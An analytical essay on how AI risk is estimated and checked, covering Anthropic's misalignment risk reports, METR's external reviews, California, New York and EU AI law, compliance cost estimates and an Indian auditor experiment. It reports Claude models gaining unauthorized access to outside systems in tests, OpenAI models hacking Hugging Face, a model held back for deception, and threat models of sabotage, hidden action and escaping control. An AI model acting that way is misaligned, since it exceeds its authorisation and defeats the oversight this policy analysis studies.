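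Anthropic first defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned behaviour after safeguards. It confines most of the analysis to eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, planting hidden flaws in code, escaping the company's control or manipulating government decisions. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks each one down in the same way, as the AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains:

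expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The three results are added together. Anthropic rated the parts as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It occurs, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely; no separate rating for harm | Somewhat likely |
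| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |

This approach is the same as in the nuclear and cyberattack estimates, except that it replaces most of the numbers with words, which can't be multiplied. Suppose "very unlikely" could mean 0.1% to 3%, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work could fail to prevent 30% to 50% of the harm. If the full harm would be 10 million deaths, the expected number of deaths is between 3,000 and 150,000. Two readers who both accept the middle row of the table could therefore disagree about the expected deaths by a factor of 50.

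In February, Anthropic (2026) described its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". It seldom does so, which is understandable because nobody has records of how often severe hidden misalignment occurs, and an exact percentage would be a guess. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that its staff did not agree on a figure. In that situation, a verbal rating is more honest than a precise number, but a range of probabilities would be just as honest and would let outsiders check the multiplication. Mowshowitz adds that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so the final rating rests partly on intuition.

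### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's argument rests mainly on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or carry out harmful acts without leaving signs that the company would notice. The evidence is that the models did poorly on tests of hidden reasoning and concealed action.

Much of the later argument uses this claim. Anthropic infers that earlier models probably had no severe, widespread misalignment because it has not seen any. It also has not seen models attempt catastrophic sabotage, and it expects to catch any model that tries repeatedly. Both inferences are reasonable if a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment, but much weaker otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim were false.

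Several arguments for safety can also fail from a common cause. For example, three arguments might all fail if models can hide what they do. If there is a 5% chance that models can, there is at least a 5% chance that all three arguments fail. Adding a fourth argument that fails under the same condition would hardly reduce that chance.

Anthropic concedes that its models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines the results. Mowshowitz thinks it undermines them more, especially if a model is dangerous. He agrees that models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but expects this to become less true as they improve.

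Some of the evidence on whether Anthropic would notice a problem comes from its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems three times during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 test records.

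That scan missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. The records included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is reassuring about these particular failures, and the models may simply have believed what they were told about the simulation. But nobody at Anthropic noticed the January incident for about seven months, and the company found it partly because outsiders were going to look at the evidence.

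### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

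The higher rating also follows from how Anthropic divides the risk. Anthropic rates the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned as "low", and treats it separately from misalignment that arises by accident. The total risk includes both kinds, so it can't be "very low" if the deliberate kind alone is "low", however reassuring the other evidence is. Mowshowitz makes this point and would himself lean towards "medium".

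Earlier changes show how imprecise verbal risk ratings can be. In April, Anthropic assessed a model called Mythos Preview and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed errors in its work and said that the same level of rigour would be inadequate for more capable models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its published description of Mythos 5, changing the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. This was only an editing mistake, but readers had no calculation they could use to determine which rating was correct.

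Anthropic also revised a risk rating after finding that a safeguard had not been working as assumed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, until April 2026. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

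A gap like this can matter more than the quality of the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but doesn't cover 5% of the traffic. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across the traffic, about 6% get through instead of 1%. Contractors are probably much less likely than the public to be attackers, so the true effect may have been far smaller. But the February assessment overstated the company's protection, and a more sophisticated risk model would have contained the same error.

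Both changes also count in Anthropic's favour. It raised two ratings against its own interest and published embarrassing facts it could have withheld, which a company that only wanted to justify its decisions would not have done. Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be useful, but changed his mind because they revealed so much.

### What "low" leaves out

It seems strange for Anthropic to call the risk low when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI. In the August report, the company also warns that if models with dangerous goals took over much of the work of research, they could do unbounded harm, up to humanity losing control of civilization.

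The statements are compatible because the misalignment rating covers only the models that existed in July 2026 and any later models they corrupt. Suppose today's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and the models companies build over the next ten years have a 1 in 4 chance. Someone who believed both figures could call the current risk low and still see a serious chance of disaster over the decade.

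The rating also excludes some harm from current models. Honest mistakes and careless work don't count as misalignment, and the eight pathways mostly describe deliberate sabotage. Mowshowitz thinks this misses a more realistic danger, in which a model does great damage while pursuing some other goal. He points to failures at OpenAI that led to a model hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He thinks much of the harm there was incidental. Anthropic also leaves cyberattacks out of its three main dangers because it considers them less likely to be catastrophic by themselves.

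Mowshowitz also objects that a company can list eight ways a disaster could happen and argue that it has dealt with each, yet show little about a ninth that nobody thought of. The eight would be a fair sample of the dangers only if the company had prepared its defences before seeing the list. The reactor study had the same weakness, because it could add up only the accidents its engineers had imagined.

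A risk assessment can legitimately have a narrow scope if it informs an equally narrow decision. For example, a low rating for Mythos 5 is good evidence about whether to keep selling it. But Anthropic also uses its risk reports to explain why it continues developing AI, which makes more powerful models arrive sooner. Someone could accept every claim about the July models and still think the company should stop building their successors, because the report doesn't estimate how dangerous those would be.

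### When is AI research automated enough?

Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold for models that automate AI research. The threshold is crossed if models could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly involve automation. In Anthropic's example of the second condition, if researchers normally achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power in a year, double the pace means an 81-fold increase.

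The company changed this definition on 8 July, a week before the August report's cut-off date. It had been discussing the case where AI tools speed up research dramatically but the overall rate of progress stays the same or falls, and it decided that this would not cross the threshold. For example, suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, but the trend looks normal, so the threshold isn't crossed.

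Anthropic chose this definition because the threshold should detect runaway acceleration. If AI tools are only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there is a good case that the trend will continue as before. This is reasonable, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic is the company the threshold constrains. Mowshowitz expects this pattern from all the leading developers. He thinks they will change a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and will treat a plainly dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it hasn't. He would rather they kept to a threshold even when it seemed too strict, because otherwise it isn't a commitment.

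Anthropic concluded that its models had not crossed the threshold by July. One test measured the share of past internal research problems that a model could correctly diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are consistent because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning and places the real danger much further off, at progress equivalent to a thousandfold increase or more in a year.

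The disagreement still matters because a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable" under the policy. Anthropic would then have to get a full external review of any heavily redacted report, and its commitments to delay could apply. But these duties take effect only if Anthropic itself concludes that the threshold has been crossed, so METR's view that it plausibly had been does not trigger them.

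### What METR could see and publish

METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's risk reports. Its first review, in May, covered Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of employees about how they used the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and the lack of detail in its answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

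A small survey can easily miss a rare opinion. If 20 employees answer a question and all of them say no, as many as 14% of the whole staff could still think the answer is yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even a large survey would have measured only what employees believed about the model.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field since its release. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. So the company's rating was probably right, but Anthropic published it before having an adequate argument for it. The missing evidence arrived within a few months because the model was already in use, but a developer could not rely on that if the model were dangerous.

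The terms of these reviews affect how much they show. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model earlier, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on its private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

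A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it. Reviewers may soften a criticism so that the company will let it be published, and readers can't tell how often a company has blocked a review. There is no sign that reviewers softened criticism or that a review was blocked here, and METR's May review was quite critical, but because of the veto, readers have to take this on trust.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team has, and it cannot veto the risk analysis they publish, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic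 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

That may well be true, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors and could speed up the whole industry. But readers get a conclusion without the evidence for it, as they did with the company's own rating. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it. METR was at least able to say that evidence had been redacted and describe what kind.

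Some critics think better access would not be enough. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and has no authority over the company. An accountant with strong social ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit, and Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have such ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

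The bank comparison is weaker than Amodei suggests, because a bank supervisor can reject a bank's model or make the bank hold more capital. German supervisors had those powers and still let banks underestimate defaults for years, so an evaluator with fewer powers may not do better. Yet METR has twice disagreed in public with an important part of Anthropic's case, which is more than most developers have allowed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in METR's pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside a company could escape control, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

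### Models that developers held back

These assessments don't always justify going ahead, and some developers have delayed models because of them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

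This is a strong counterexample, because OpenAI gave up a release that was only weeks away in a highly competitive market. It also shows the advantage of setting a standard before testing. OpenAI could have argued that a somewhat more deceptive model added little to the total risk from AI, but it did not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to see that the model had failed. However, the delay was not long, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

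Anthropic also said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, though it may have had commercial reasons as well, such as the cost of running the model or a wish not to help competitors. Axios noted that Anthropic was not slowing development more broadly. Anthropic has kept using the model internally, and the dangers of automated research and sabotage arise mainly from internal use.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It took both steps without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so the competitor clauses have not stopped it from acting alone.

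Six weeks is a short delay, though, and smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Their estimate partly supports Anthropic's original argument that one company can do little by itself. Such a small delay is also weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop for a year while its rivals continued.

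None of these decisions weakened a legal requirement, and there seems to be no public case of a developer using a risk assessment to weaken one. When Anthropic dropped its absolute limit in February, it loosened a voluntary promise, and it justified the change by citing its competitors' behaviour rather than claiming that its own models were safe. But some laws now rely on safety frameworks that developers write for themselves, so a developer that rewrites its framework may also change what the law requires of it.

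## Cost and risk figures in the making of AI law

California and New York have passed laws that rely on developers' own safety frameworks, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. Under all three, the developer chooses the capability thresholds and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed them. They differ mainly in what an official can do about a judgement that looks wrong. Suppose again that a developer thinks attackers could get past its filters one time in a hundred, while an official thinks they could do so one time in ten.

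### California: holding developers to their own promises

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply. They must follow that framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model.

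The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as material, so the developer decides that too.

An official who thinks the filters fail one time in ten can do little about it, because the law gives nobody the power to reject an assessment or stop a release. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, and only if the developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement. The rule against false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an honest but mistaken estimate would probably not be penalized.

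A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's July change to its threshold for automated research shows how this might work. Once a developer has changed a threshold and explained why, the law requires it to follow the new one.

SB 53 is stricter about baselines. It excludes the risk from information that people could already find in a similar form, but only if they could find it somewhere other than in another AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't discount the risk from its model's advice on weapons because a rival's chatbot gives the same advice.

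A low risk estimate also cannot exempt a developer from the law, because coverage depends on computing power and revenue. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the computing limit, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models.

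Earlier versions of the bill gave outsiders more power. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to opponents' concerns by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. They also made assessments of models that developers use internally confidential. Several business associations still opposed the narrower bill or wanted further amendments, while Anthropic supported it.

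SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party evaluations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put the law into practice, says SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards because they have much of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. This seems to overstate the law's power to verify, because the state's emergency office receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use but has no right to repeat a developer's tests. The Carnegie report is more convincing when it describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, and it accepts that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

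### New York: a stronger bill, then a similar law

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that standard, a court could have decided whether filters that failed one time in a hundred were good enough. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the original bill gave the Attorney General access to unredacted safety protocols.

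Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, signed in March 2026, replaced much of the bill with text from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

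New York did keep some additions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. A new office in the state's financial regulator, funded by developers, can require them to report or publish more information. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a covered model in the state, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not safety. The office could perhaps demand details of how the developer tested its filters, but the act doesn't let it replace the developer's estimate with its own.

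### The European Union: the developer's assessment, with a regulator behind it

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter requirements for the assessment itself. A developer must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". It must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin that allows for weak tests, safeguards that attackers get around and the past accuracy of similar assessments. A bank that had adjusted its default estimates for past accuracy would have had to raise them.

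Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more if asked. This gives officials some of what the FDA gets from drug companies, although they could rarely tell from five samples how often a filter fails.

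CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that under the European code developers choose how much risk to accept but must commit to it in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a release. They can update their frameworks, but they have to record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The public sees much less, because developers need to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. An outside critic may therefore learn more under California's law than under the code.

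The code doesn't require a developer to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense, since a thief would gain little. But one company could end the duty for every developer with a weaker model by releasing a strong one for download.

The main difference from the American laws is that European officials can act on their own view of the risk. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order developers to take corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An official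 who doubted the filters could therefore test them and order better ones.

CSET expects regulators to presume that developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are complying with the AI Act, but the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, still have to comply with the Act.

The AI Office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.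 So far there is no public example of the office overruling a developer's risk assessment.

### What California's automated-decision rules would cost

A risk estimate affects how a company complies with these laws, but a cost estimate can lead regulators to weaken a rule before it takes effect. This seems to have happened with California's rules on automated decisions. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write the rules. Under the agency's 2024 draft, a business that used automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending, would have had to tell people and generally let them opt out. The draft also covered extensive profiling and the use of personal data to train the technology.

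Economists working for the state estimated that this part of the draft would cost businesses about $835 million in the first year. Rinehart (2025) sets out their assumptions in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*. Each affected business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour, or about $27,300 at the midpoint. California's privacy law covered 52,326 businesses, but the economists didn't know how many of them the new rules would affect, so they averaged the results for 25%, 50% and 100%, which is equivalent to assuming 58%.

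That assumption greatly affects the cost, which ranges from $286 million with the lowest share of businesses and the fewest hours to $1.7 billion with the highest share and the most hours. The economists also based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts had told them about other parts of the package.

Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that the official figure is too low. Many small businesses would have to hire contractors, and Rinehart cites a market rate of $395 an hour for engineers. That is a fair criticism, but Rinehart's own ten-year totals are hard to reconcile with the official figures. The state expected the rules to cost $125 million to $250 million a year after the first year. Its figures add up to between $2 billion and $3.1 billion over ten years, even without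 discounting. Rinehart puts the discounted total at $18 billion to $28 billion "using the SRIA's numbers" (the state's assessment), about nine times as much.

Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the first year, two gave higher figures than the state, and ChatGPT's range of 80 to 300 hours was mostly lower. Rinehart treats the results as a sign that official estimates are too optimistic, but admits the results are not definitive. Nobody had checked the chatbots' answers against a real company's costs.

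### What the agency cut

In spring 2025, business groups, state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed the agency to scale back its draft rules. They objected to the cost and the possible harm to innovation, and some also thought the agency was exceeding its authority. In May its board narrowed the draft. It removed behavioural advertising from the rules and dropped the opt-outs for extensive profiling and for training. It also limited the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The earlier draft had also covered tools that substantially helped a person decide.

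The agency's staff then lowered the first-year estimate for this part to $143 million and predicted that 90% of businesses would no longer have to comply. Nearly all of the reduction came from assuming that the rules would apply to 10% of the 52,326 businesses instead of 58%. Multiplying the old cost per business by this smaller number of businesses gives almost exactly the new estimate, so the estimated cost for a business that still had to comply had barely changed.

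The state estimated benefits of $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. But these came from preventing cybercrime, mainly through cybersecurity audits in another part of the package. The assessment put no dollar value on sparing someone an unfair rejection for a job or a loan. In the assessment, therefore, narrowing the automated-decision rules saved about $690 million in the first year without losing any benefits. EPA's analyses of toxic air pollutants had the same weakness.

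Opponents could also quote a larger figure than the automated-decision rules justified. The whole package would have cost about $3.4 billion in its first year, but $2 billion of that was for the audits and only a quarter was for automated decisions.

Of the AI rules considered here, this one is the most likely to have been weakened partly by a cost estimate. The agency removed provisions that opponents had called expensive and publicized the saving. The estimate probably wasn't decisive by itself, because the complaint that the agency lacked authority didn't depend on the rule's cost. Political pressure might have produced the same result even if the official figure had been half as large.

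There are still good reasons to count the costs. Spending $27,300 on programming would take about 9% of the yearly profit of a business that makes $300,000, but only about 0.009% for one that makes $300 million. A regulator that estimates the cost per business can see this difference and exempt small firms or give them more time. California's legislators similarly added a revenue threshold to SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained as a way to avoid overburdening startups. The official figure, based on hours of programming, also leaves out the useful products that a business delays or never offers, so it may have missed some of the harm done by the rules as well as the harm they would have prevented.

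Official estimates are often poor, and can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies' work. The review found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Savings as a reason to amend the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to EU digital laws, including the AI Act, that it said would save businesses and public administrations up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure also covers changes to data and cybersecurity laws, so it isn't the saving from changing the AI rules alone. For the AI Act, the Commission expected savings of at least €225 million a year from letting somewhat larger companies use the simpler paperwork already allowed for small ones.

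More than 120 civil-society groups condemned the proposals as a major reduction in people's digital rights. Critics also objected that the Commission had published a staff analysis instead of a full impact assessment. The savings are easy to express in euros, but the figure does not show how many people a faulty hiring or credit system might harm while the rules are delayed.

The delay became law in 2026. The rules for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending, will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028, a year longer than before. The same amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who haven't consented.

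The savings figures probably did little to cause the delay. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, which was a good reason to postpone the rules regardless of cost. The Commission had already promised to cut administrative burdens by 25%, and by 35% for small businesses, so the savings estimates published afterwards mostly measured progress towards that goal. The changes also kept the main safety duties for the most powerful models, and the AI Office got its enforcement powers on the original date.

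### Could federal review block an AI rule?

The United States has no comparable federal law on advanced AI, but an agency writing a major rule would normally have to submit a cost-benefit analysis to OIRA, the White House review office. Several people could then use the analysis against the rule.

Officials often choose a rule before they write the analysis, so the agency itself may be less likely to decide that the costs are too high. Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn looked at 167 major rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that agencies had put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of them. An analysis without numbers gives officials little reason to change their minds.

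Companies and other agencies can attack the analysis too, though they may find it easier to attack the rule on other grounds. OIRA has more direct power, but it can rarely stop a rule the president wants. Agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules it reviews, usually not because of the figures alone. OIRA has more influence over narrow technical rules with a detailed analysis, where it can point to a calculation and ask for a looser limit. A broad duty to manage catastrophic risk would give it fewer calculations to dispute.

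Courts are less predictable. They usually ask only whether the agency gave a reasonable explanation, and most challenges concern an agency's authority or procedure. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a financial rule even though the agency couldn't quantify its main benefit, which was helping to prevent crises. The judges said the law did not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Two years earlier, the same court had struck down the SEC's rule on shareholders' candidates for company boards because the SEC had failed to estimate costs. A rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe looks more like the one upheld in 2013, but another panel might treat it like the SEC's rule.

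This record suggests that cost-benefit review alone was unlikely to stop a federal AI rule that an administration wanted. But the evidence is limited, and much of it predates two important changes.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They still review separately whether an agency's analysis was reasonable, so the ruling didn't directly make cost-benefit analysis harder to defend. The ruling matters more for an agency that relies on an old law to regulate AI. If a court finds that Congress never gave the agency that power, the rule fails no matter how good the analysis is.

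The second change came from the White House in January 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, and to offset the cost of new rules. An AI rule could therefore have benefits far above its costs and still fail because the agency couldn't find enough other costs to remove. Such limits may have less effect than they appear to. The Government Accountability Office examined nine cases in which rules were repealed or relaxed in Trump's first term, when agencies had to identify two rules for each new one, and found that eight would probably have happened anyway. The January order also exempts national security rules, which might include some on AI and weapons. A second order, in February, extended OIRA's review to independent agencies.

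A political decision settled the outcome of one proposed federal AI rule before cost-benefit review could. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies but, as Rinehart notes, did not convert the hours into dollars. Industry groups said the estimate was much too low. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

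The rule would be cheap even by the figures from the industry's side of that argument. One technology executive quoted by Rinehart guessed that it might cost a company up to $815,500 a year, or about $12 million for all 15 companies. At $14.2 million per death avoided, the rule would pay for itself if it prevented roughly one expected death a year. Reducing the yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people by about one in a million would be enough. A developer would need an extremely low risk estimate to show that such a rule wasn't worth its cost.

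A safeguard that costs $5 billion a year would have to reduce the probability of the accident by about 1 in 2,800. Whether it could do that depends on how likely the accident was to begin with.

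## Who should produce and check AI risk estimates

An AI developer usually supplies the estimate of how dangerous its model is, because it has the model, the test results and most of the people who understand them. Drug companies are in a similar position, but regulators reanalyse their data. Governments and AI companies are now trying several ways to get a second opinion. The value of that opinion depends partly on who hires the person giving it, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India measured how large this effect can be.

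### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly emissions audit by an auditor they hire and pay. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for filing false reports, and could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row. Even so, factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while taking the required samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

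*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

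The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

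The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre from an average of 191, which is still far above the limit of 30. This helps to explain why hardly any more factories met the limits. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison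 group account for part of it. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped. But the parts probably depend on one another. Without spot checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

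### How much of this would work for AI

Spot checks would work well for AI test results, because outsiders can give the same model the same tasks and tools and see whether they get the same score. If a developer misreports five of its 50 results and outsiders repeat ten at random, they have a 69% chance of picking at least one false result. But nobody can check the probability of a catastrophe by repeating it. The Gujarat method could therefore make the evidence behind a risk estimate more reliable, but it would not check the judgement that turns the evidence into a probability.

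Randomly assigning evaluators would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a few organizations have the skills and access to evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of them specialize in one danger. A lottery among two or three candidates adds little. A public body could still choose the evaluator, so that a developer couldn't replace one that had criticized it.

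The Gujarat auditors also often made up their figures, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do that. METR, for example, has publicly disagreed with parts of Anthropic's risk reports. So changing who pays would probably improve AI reviews by much less than 80%.

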